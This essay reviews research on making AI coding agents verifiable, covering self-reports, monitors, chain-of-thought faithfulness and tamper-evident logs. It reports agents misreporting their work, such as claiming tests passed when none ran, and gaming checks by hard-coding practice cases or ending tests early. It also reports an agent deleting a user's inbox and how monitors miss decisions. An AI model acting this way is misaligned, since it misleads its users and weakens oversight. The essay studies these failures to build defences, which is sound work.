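# Design measures that make AI agents verifiable and trustworthy to the people who work with them

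## Why an inventive, autonomous agent is hard to trust

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. People use agents to write software, search scientific literature, sort email and run experiments. The people who hand over these tasks normally don't watch each step, since that would remove most of the benefit of delegating, so they rely on work that nobody saw. Engineers have responded with safeguards, including records of what the agent did, rules that a program can check, limits on what the agent can reach, tests of the finished product, and requests for approval along the way. These safeguards are meant to make claims about the agent *verifiable*, meaning that someone else can check them from evidence without taking the agent's word.

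### One short run

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to make the website faster. The model only produces text, so it cannot change the website directly. Ordinary software called the *scaffold* passes the owner's request to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model writes a short plan (find the slow pages, then fix them) followed by a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format, to read the file that builds the product page. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then requests a timing script, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result, four seconds per page. The model goes on to request an edit, a test run and another timing. When the model's output contains no tool call, the scaffold shows it to the owner as the final answer.

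Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe a loop in which a program runs one text predictor repeatedly, each time feeding in the original request, the latest result and a summary of earlier steps. They reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model's output determines the next step. They call a system a workflow if a developer set the steps in advance.

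*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studies real coding sessions using three records from each run. The agent writes a plan at the start and a *self-report* at the end, which is its own account of what it did. The scaffold writes the third record, a *log* of tool calls and results, as the calls happen. The agent doesn't influence the log's wording, so an owner can check the plan and the self-report against it.

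### Creativity against control

"Creative" here means only that the agent finds a solution that the person delegating did not list. This is close to the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of a creative result as new, surprising and valuable, which Franceschelli and Musolesi adopt for judging an agent's output. The shop owner was thinking of smaller images or a bigger server. The agent instead discovers that the product page sends the database forty separate queries and replaces them with one, which delights the owner.

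Franceschelli and Musolesi add that creativity can lie in the finished product or in the individual steps, and that one does not imply the other. Ordinary steps can add up to a strange result, so a person overseeing an agent could approve every step and still not have approved the outcome.

The freedom that produced the single query could also have produced something the owner would hate. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, treat this as a basic tension between creativity and control. They discuss open-ended search, in which algorithms keep producing new things without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. The designer of such a system sets the incentives and environment and then waits to see what emerges, so the job is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. The designer's goals, including harmlessness, can be lost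 either when they are translated into incentives for the algorithm to optimise or when those incentives shape the drives that the resulting agents acquire.

Ecoffet and his co-authors illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies pursuing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything; in the other, a central agency picks the topics and restricts who may tell whom. The second would probably make poor progress, while the first would discover new weapons along with its other advances. Ecoffet and his co-authors do not claim to know the best mixture of freedom and control, and they cite past attempts at control that succeeded and failed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which shows that people can sometimes steer an open-ended process after the fact. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads failed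 to control it and did great ecological damage.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2025, restate the tension for systems built on language models and give it a formal shape. Let $A_t$ be the system's output at time $t$, let $M_t$ be the predictions of an observer who has seen every output up to then, and let $L$ be the observer's prediction error. The system counts as producing novelty if, for every later time $t'$, there is a still later time $t^*$ at which

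$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})].$$

An observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always encounter a later output that is harder to predict. On this definition, an open-ended system is inherently unpredictable, and better engineering does not change that. Sheth and colleagues conclude that such AI "trades control for creativity". More encouragingly for a collaborator, the definition also requires the system to be *learnable*, meaning that someone who has watched it for longer can better predict the same future output.

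The shop's agent is much less open-ended than evolution, since it has a goal and it stops. But Sheth and colleagues place partly adaptive systems on a continuum with fully open-ended ones, and even the weaker form of the tension is enough to cause trouble, because an owner who welcomes unlisted solutions cannot predict which one the agent will produce.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or publishing the agent's edits unread. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system does what the person relies on it to do.

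People can trust automation too much or too little. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their benefit. Lee and See call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also want trust to be specific to particular functions and moments. For example, a shop owner might sensibly let an agent restyle a page unsupervised but still read every line of code that touches the database.

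Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways in which machines can give their users assurance, go further and argue that designers should calibrate what people do. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust that users reported, but the users' behaviour did not match those reports. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on a system where it deserves it and checking it where it does not, whatever the user feels.

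Lee and See also note that reliable, efficient automation may need algorithms too complex for anyone to follow, which is a serious problem for inventive agents. In some settings, a simpler and less capable machine could serve better because its users can judge when to rely on it. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced people's trust more than a large but constant error, which people can work around.

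### What a human team-mate needs

Research on teamwork between people and machines describes this difficulty in more practical terms. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need from each other when they work together, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns much of this into three requirements for robots. *Observability* means that teammates can see what is relevant about an agent's status and its knowledge of the task. *Predictability* means that they can foresee its actions well enough to plan their own. *Directability* means that they can change what it does, with anything from a warning to an order.

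Creativity makes an agent less predictable, as Klein and colleagues anticipated when they warned that "by making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable". Some artists want surprise for its own sake, but it is a problem when an agent is working on a live database. An agent can stay observable and directable while it invents, but people then have to rely more on both properties. If Sheth and colleagues are right that longer observation improves prediction, observability also restores some of the lost predictability.

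Design measures need not make an inventive agent fully predictable. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A shop owner needs to foresee that the agent will leave customers' records unchanged, but not every database query it will run. Klein and colleagues describe how policies, which are externally imposed limits on an agent's behaviour, make the actions they cover more predictable and leave the rest open. They also point out that partners can tolerate unexpected behaviour if they are told about it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital switches on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers know not to count on the usual rules.

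### The arithmetic of long tasks

Longer runs make all of this worse. In one collection of real coding work, the median session takes 59 actions. If each action carries a 1% chance of a serious slip, the chance of at least one in a session of that length is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45%. With a 0.1% chance per action, it drops to about 6%. Getting it down to 1% would take an agent that slips about once in 5,900 actions.

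Multiplying 0.99 by itself like this assumes that the chance of a slip stays at 1% throughout and that slips are independent, meaning that a slip in one action makes a slip in the next neither more nor less likely. If each action still has a 1% chance of a slip but slips are not independent, the chance of at least one slip can be anywhere from 1%, if all the slips happen in the same runs, to 59%, if no run contains more than one.

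Real errors cluster. An agent that has mistaken the live database for the test copy will repeat the mistake in every call that follows. Tasks also differ in risk. If half of them carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per action, the average is still 1% per action, but only about 35% of runs contain a slip. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites data collected by METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

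An agent's accuracy on each step can also change with the length of the task. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao asked for either a shorter or a longer series of steps and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered that accuracy every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to website repairs, but the result weakens the case for testing an agent on short jobs and extrapolating to long ones.

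Researchers have not settled how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time could explain their data. Each agent would then have a half-life, and the pattern would suggest that agents recovered badly from earlier mistakes. But a constant risk would make the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues had measured a ratio of four to six. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish this decline, because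 a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve.

So the 45% is an illustration, not a measured failure rate. It also counts all serious slips equally, though some are much harder to undo than others. Of the 355,942 tool calls that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Many of those were presumably intentional. The low share suggests that a safeguard could check the most dangerous commands closely without interrupting much else, though it could miss irreversible actions that don't resemble a delete command, such as emailing every customer.

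### The shop's three rules, and three ways to let the owner down

The website job will serve as the running example, with three *obligations* attached. An obligation is something the agent must do, or must never do, and owes to a named party, here the owner:

- The agent must never write to the customer table, the part of the database that holds names, addresses and orders.
- The site's tests must pass after the agent's last edit and before it publishes anything.
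- The agent must tell the owner of any departure from its plan.

An agent can let its user down through *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. For example, it might notice that duplicate customer records slow down the login page and delete them. Sheth and colleagues describe a real case that involved no inventiveness. An agent built with OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, was working in a user's email inbox under an instruction to confirm before acting. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses old material discarded that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely.

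The agent's report can also badly mislead its owner, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose the tests pass at action 40, the agent makes one more edit at action 52, and it publishes at action 53 without rerunning the tests. If the agent then reports that all tests pass, an owner who reads only that report can't tell that the result predates the last edit.

The hardest failure to catch is a solution that is valid but unwanted. Suppose the agent stores a finished copy of each product page and refreshes it once an hour. The site is now very fast, the tests pass and the customer table is untouched, but the shop can show an old price for up to an hour after it changes. If the plan mentioned stored pages, the agent has broken none of the three obligations. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, describes a more obvious case. A coding agent running on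 the model Qwen3.6 was supposed to build an agent for analysing databases, but delivered a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two practice cases and ran queries written for those cases. Its practice score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and finished at 96.

Four questions help in judging any measure against such failures: what claim does it support, what is the evidence for that claim, who checks the evidence, and what must the checker assume? For the claim that the tests passed after the last edit, the evidence is the order of entries in the log, which a few lines of code can check for the owner. The owner still has to assume that the scaffold recorded every edit and that the agent could not alter the log. The log holds no evidence for the separate claim that those tests would have detected an out-of-date price.

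## The agent's own account of its work

The easiest evidence to get about a run is what the agent writes about it. This includes the plan, the self-report, the visible reasoning that many models produce while they work, and the agent's explanation of a particular change if the owner asks for one. Many people rely on this text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers described overseeing agents mostly through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

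The process that chooses an agent's edits also writes the description of them, so one mistake can corrupt both. For example, an agent that has mistaken the live database for the test copy will report that it changed the test copy. By contrast, an engineer decides what a fuel gauge measures and connects it to the tank, so a driver who misreads the map doesn't affect the gauge. Older research on trust in automation, including Lee and See's, assumed that a designer had chosen what the operator sees.

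An owner who uses an agent's self-report as evidence has to assume that the report matches what happened and that the agent picked out what the owner would want to know. Real coding sessions give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### How much a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers using coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used the Claude Code scaffold. To compare prose with tool calls, they reduced the plan, the log and the self-report to sequences of actions, each classed as one of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing task lists or sub-agents, and everything else. A language model split the plans into steps and the self-reports into claims.

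Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. If $L$ is the log, $R$ is the self-report, and $M_R$ is the set of logged actions that at least one claim in $R$ refers to, then

$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|M_R|}{|L|}.$$

Across 5,115 sessions the average was 0.906, so a typical self-report referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of that figure follows from the way it is calculated. The median session had 59 actions, the median self-report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A four-claim report on a 59-action session therefore cannot score below 55/59, or 0.93, however well the agent wrote it. An owner also wouldn't want a sentence about every file the agent opened, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

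They also showed the self-report alone to the model that had extracted the claims and asked it to list the types of action the text implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which is high only if the list includes few actions that didn't happen and misses few that did. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The brevity of the self-reports explains much of this low score too, since a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

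More worryingly, the reports were about equally thin whether or not the work went well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines of code. The share a reader could recover from the report was unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan. So an owner can't treat an unusually thin report as a warning sign.

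### Drift toward the plan

The shop's third rule requires the agent to tell the owner of any departure from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured such departures in the 2,646 sessions that had both a recoverable plan and a log. For a plan $P$,

$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent took every planned step in the planned order and 1 if the two records have no action type in common. It averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later had to correct the work (the odds ratio was 1.00), so departing from a plan is not in itself a sign of bad work.

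Low divergence doesn't show that the work was good either. Suppose the shop's agent planned to read the code, edit it and run the tests, and did all three in order before making the untested edit at action 52 and publishing. Its divergence would be 0, even though it broke the second rule.

The study's third measure compares the self-report with both other records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first define containment, the share of the report's sequence that fits inside another record $X$, and then take a difference that they call repair:

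$$C(R,X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L).$$

Suppose an agent planned to read, edit and test but skipped the test, and its report describes all three steps. The report matches the plan fully and the log by two-thirds, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report matches the plan better than it matches the work.

The repair index runs from −1 to 1. Its median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But they leaned further toward the plan as the work departed from it. An increase in divergence from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.771 increase in the index. Controlling for the lengths of the three records reduced this slope only slightly, to 0.731.

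The definitions produce part of this slope. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log. Repair can therefore be positive only if the agent departs from the plan. The study does not separate this effect from the agents' actual writing habits. The share of sessions with positive repair also depends heavily on the formula. It was 38.7% with containment and 73.1% with a symmetric alternative, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected because it penalises comparing a short report with a long log.

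Their result concerns the order of steps that a report implies. They do not claim that agents meant to mislead anyone or that the reported outcomes were false. They do not identify the cause, which could be training toward tidy stories, summaries that anchor on the plan, or something else.

### "All tests pass"

The study's method failed to establish how often the claims are wrong, which is what an owner would most like to know. Simple rules, such as looking for a named file in the log, could settle 45.2% of the claims. For most of the others, a language model judged whether the log supported the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They accepted 36% of them, while the model accepted 67%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

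The errors mostly favoured the agent. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the human coding rejected, and in 7 it did the reverse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true rate of unsupported claims is probably higher than their pipeline's estimate of 35.3%. The 99 hand-coded claims can't supply a better estimate, because they were drawn only from cases that the rules had left open and were balanced across the model's verdicts. The step that extracted plans did better, scoring 0.814 against hand coding, above the threshold of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand.

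The individual cases still show how an agent's report can differ from what it did. One agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions in which it only read files and searched the text of the test files, without ever running the tests. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only displays the project's status. A third claimed to have created a numbered pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some configuration files.

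The repair index would probably miss the first case, because a text search and a test run both count as executing a command, so the false report matches the log. To find the error, a person or program has to check which command ran. Errors are hardest to find in outcome claims such as "the bug is fixed", which made up 32% of all claims, because a list of actions doesn't directly confirm the state of the world they describe.

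### Choices that nobody mentioned

A self-report can also leave out the one decision the owner would have wanted to make, even if every sentence in it is true. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find such decisions. The monitors are language models that read an agent's work and point out what the user should check. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples. The shop's stored pages, which can show an old price for up to an hour, could fall under any of the three.

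SpecGAP covers cases like the one where the owner never said how fresh a price must be. To build it, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing software projects and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer specifies. SilentSwap covers cases where the owner did specify the behaviour. The documents stay intact, but five behaviours in each project's code differ from them, and the project's existing tests still pass. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor reads everything up to the objection and has to name the decision at issue, citing one or two entries as evidence.

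Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. On FeedbackTrace, two other models graded each answer 1 for a full match with the decision at issue, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The best average was 0.518 and the worst 0.258, even though the prompt had told the monitors that every session contained such a decision. On SpecGAP, the best F1 score for finding the missing requirements was 0.558. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did best at describing the changed behaviours in SilentSwap, scoring 0.730 under a rule that gives a project full marks only if the monitor gets all five right.

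In real use, no one would tell a monitor in advance that there was something to find. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. They gave each monitor either the raw history or a version sorted by their tool. The tool uses fixed rules to group each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and links every item to its source.

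| Monitor | Input | Flagged when a decision needed checking | Flagged when none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sorted | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Sorted | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Sorted | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so the owner would still have to check every session. Sorting the evidence helped the other two, mainly by cutting false alarms, but both still missed more than 40% of the decisions that mattered.

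Evidence was harder to find in longer sessions. With raw input, three of the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. When Sun and colleagues examined those three monitors' failures on FeedbackTrace with sorted input, they found that the relevant events were in the input every time, but the monitors had not identified which decision mattered to the user. All eight monitors ran with reasoning off or set to low, so these scores probably understate what the same models could do with more reasoning.

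Sun and colleagues also built their tool into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a review step and ran five tasks with and without it. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. Without the review step, it reported that the check had passed, although the program had only reused a stored response and sent no live request. With the review step, the agent found the stored response and stated that the live connection remained unverified. This resembles the "All tests pass" case and suggests that an agent can correct its own report if it is made to check the evidence first. But they ran each condition only once, and the difference was sometimes small. In another task, the agent disclosed its assumption even without the review step, though only after acting on it.

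### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If that text reflects how the model reached its decision, it can provide information missing from both the log and the self-report, such as why the agent skipped a test. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from 2025 on agents that ended tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

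Researchers call visible reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several reasons why visible reasoning may be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards, or the text may help the model compute the answer without describing the computation.

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with the written reasoning, so they test indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two common kinds of test. In one, researchers alter the written reasoning and observe whether the answer changes as expected. In the other, they plant a cue in the question, such as a hint that points to one option, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue in the cases where it changed the answer.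 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is the best-known study of the second kind. According to Naru News, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it.

Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that this kind of test proves less than it seems to. A model with a limited budget for writing may leave out an influential cue, which makes its reasoning text incomplete rather than false. That distinction matters for understanding models, but in either case a consideration can shape the agent's decision without appearing in the text. The shop owner therefore has good reason to check if the reasoning mentions skipping the tests, but finding no such mention is only weak evidence that the tests ran.

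Reading a model's reasoning helps most when the model cannot do the task without writing it down, because the important steps then have to appear in the text. It also helps if the model has little ability to shape that text on demand. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models have little of this control and called the result reassuring for safety.

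In November, the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined how the way developers build models affects both conditions. Better basic training and some changes of architecture improved what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase models' control over the text of their reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

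The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar view on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that a typical safeguard has one AI model review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor has to rely more on the actions.

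Users can't easily find out how faithfully a given model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports. One outside team has tested 18 leading models with a common method, so those models can be compared. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which this activity contained information about whether an answer was correct, while the written reasoning did not. But customers of commercial agents don't have the access needed to do this.

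### Training models to report their own lapses

If self-reports leave out bad news, developers can try to train models to include it. Ordinary training rewards answers that look successful, so admitting a failure may lower the model's reward. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewards the answer and the admission separately. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a second text that should state how far it complied with its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the original answer.

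They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in this way and tested it on situations outside its training, including some where it had an opportunity to cheat or ignore instructions. When the model concealed a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

The shop's owner could have the scaffold ask the agent after every run whether it kept each of the three rules. This would be more useful than asking "what did you do?", because it covers what the owner cares about. The method assumes that the model can earn the reward more easily by admitting a lapse than by hiding it, and Joglekar and colleagues found only partial support for that. It also assumes that the model can recognise the lapse. An agent that has mistaken a text search for a test run doesn't know it has a lapse to admit. An admission is therefore a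 good reason to investigate, but a report of no lapses doesn't establish that the tests ran.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people decide when to rely on the agent. In experiments with simpler AI systems, explanations often didn't help with this. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people solve problems with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

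*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting a system's advice, for example by having them decide first and see the system's suggestion afterwards. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

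Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that people had trouble verifying an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A redesigned interface meant to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In a 2026 study of four software engineers, the engineers' attention declined as a task went on, and they overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. So replacing the self-report with the full log won't help much by itself. People would have more to read and might feel surer of their judgement without judging any better, just as reviewers who read finished code still miss defects in it.

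### Tying each claim to its evidence

The most promising fix is to keep the self-report short and give the owner a link under each claim to the logged action that supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe several research tools from 2026 that take this approach. LEDGER builds a graph linking an agent's claims to the evidence in its session, so that an auditor can trace them. TRACER records the supporting tool result as the agent writes each claim, and HANSEL extracts the relevant evidence from a web-browsing agent's history.

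What the link must point to depends on the kind of claim. "I posted a review comment" is easy to link because a single tool call posted the comment. "All tests pass" needs a link to the action that verified it, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should mark any outcome claim without such a link. That interface would have marked the claim by the agent that only searched its test files. The shop's agent did run the tests at action 40 but then edited the code at action 52, so the program that checks the link must also confirm that no edit came after the test run.

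They also suggest displaying the plan beside the log and marking each planned step that has no matching action and each action that wasn't in any plan. The shop's owner could then check the third rule without relying on the agent to report its departures from the plan. With a median of six planned steps against 59 actions, though, most actions would be marked, so the display would need to group them.

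A program can easily link a claim to evidence when the claim names a file or a command, but the model that judged the less specific claims in the study was far too lenient. A tool that relied on a similar judge would add links that make unsupported claims look supported, which may be worse than having no links. Even with the right evidence, the monitors in AgentMonBench often misinterpreted what it meant for the user. Links also can't help people check a decision that the self-report never mentions, because there is no claim to attach them to.

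Claims about what the agent did *not* do have to be checked against the whole log. If the agent reports that it never wrote to the customer table, no single entry can support the claim, so a checker has to search for any action that contradicts it. The search could miss a script that changes the table without naming it in the command. The result also depends on the log being complete and unaltered, and the software around the agent should make any tampering detectable.

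## Records the agent does not write

The scaffold's log is better evidence than a self-report because the agent doesn't write it. But whoever controls the machine that stores the log can usually edit it. Suppose the shop's owner hires a web agency that runs the agent on its own servers. If the site breaks and the owner asks for a refund, the agency has a reason to delete the entry showing that the agent published without rerunning the tests. The agent could also edit the log if its command line can reach the log's folder.

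### What a log has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor eventually has to give, which they write as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma).$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is whether the action complied with a stated policy, $r$ is the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. If any of these is missing, the verdict is incomplete or nobody can rely on it.

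A log can list every action and still fail this test. If an entry reads "ran a database query" but omits the query, the owner cannot tell whether the agent wrote to the customer table. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when a program checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log has too little information to decide. They prove that the result is always the third if the rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, however long the log is. A log that records each test run but not its result therefore cannot show whether the agent followed the shop's second rule.

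The same action can be innocent or suspicious depending on its context. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy. A log can also fail to show who is responsible. If the shop's agent hands the images to a second agent, which calls an outside service, a log that names only the second agent doesn't show who asked for the work.

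Recording all this takes little time. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policies, and records the tool, its full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the delays in a session of 59 actions would total about half a second, while a language model often needs 1 to 30 seconds for a single response. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

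Nian and colleagues also tested a fallback for when the log is lost. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to 22–24%. The method can't show whether an action broke a rule, so it doesn't replace a log.

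### Linking the entries with hashes

Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues compared protected their records against undetected changes. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string.

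In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where the two bars mean that the program joins the texts before hashing them. The end of the website run might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
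|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 40: ran the tests, all passed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Action 52: edited the product page | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Action 53: published the site | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose the agency tries to hide the late edit by changing entry 2 to "read the product page". The hash of the new text and 7c1e is, say, 51f3, but entry 3 still contains b94a, so a program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. If the agency also puts 51f3 into entry 3, that entry's hash is no longer 20d7.

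The agency could recompute every later hash in this way and produce a consistent false log. The owner can detect the change only with a copy of the final hash, 20d7, from before the edit. That short string is enough to check the whole log. The owner can also use it to detect whether the agency has cut off the last entries, since a shortened chain is consistent but ends in a different hash.

The recording program can also digitally sign each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An agent that can edit the log but can't read the private key can't forge an entry. But the agency operating the agent may control the key, and could then rewrite the log and sign it again. A draft by Emirdag at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would give the chain to a custodian independent of the agency, which issues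 a receipt for each record it accepts. The owner then has to assume that the custodian and the agency are not colluding.

Even an intact chain can't show that the log is complete. A recorder that watches the scaffold's tool calls will miss a change that someone makes through a separate connection to the database. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a broken test program reports success after running no tests, entry 1 is false from the start, and the chain preserves it unchanged.

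### No action without an entry

A complete log needs a design in which unrecorded actions fail. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes such a design, with four main components. The *planner*, which includes the model, proposes an action. The *gateway* checks the proposal against the permissions for the task and signs a decision to allow or deny it. The *effector* carries out allowed actions and is the only component with the passwords and keys needed to change anything. The *recorder* keeps a signed hash chain.

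Before making a change, the effector has to send an entry to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If the agent in the website run wrote a script to connect directly to the shop's database, the database would reject the connection because the script has no password. Since the entry comes first, every change that succeeds is in the log, though the log may also list changes that failed.

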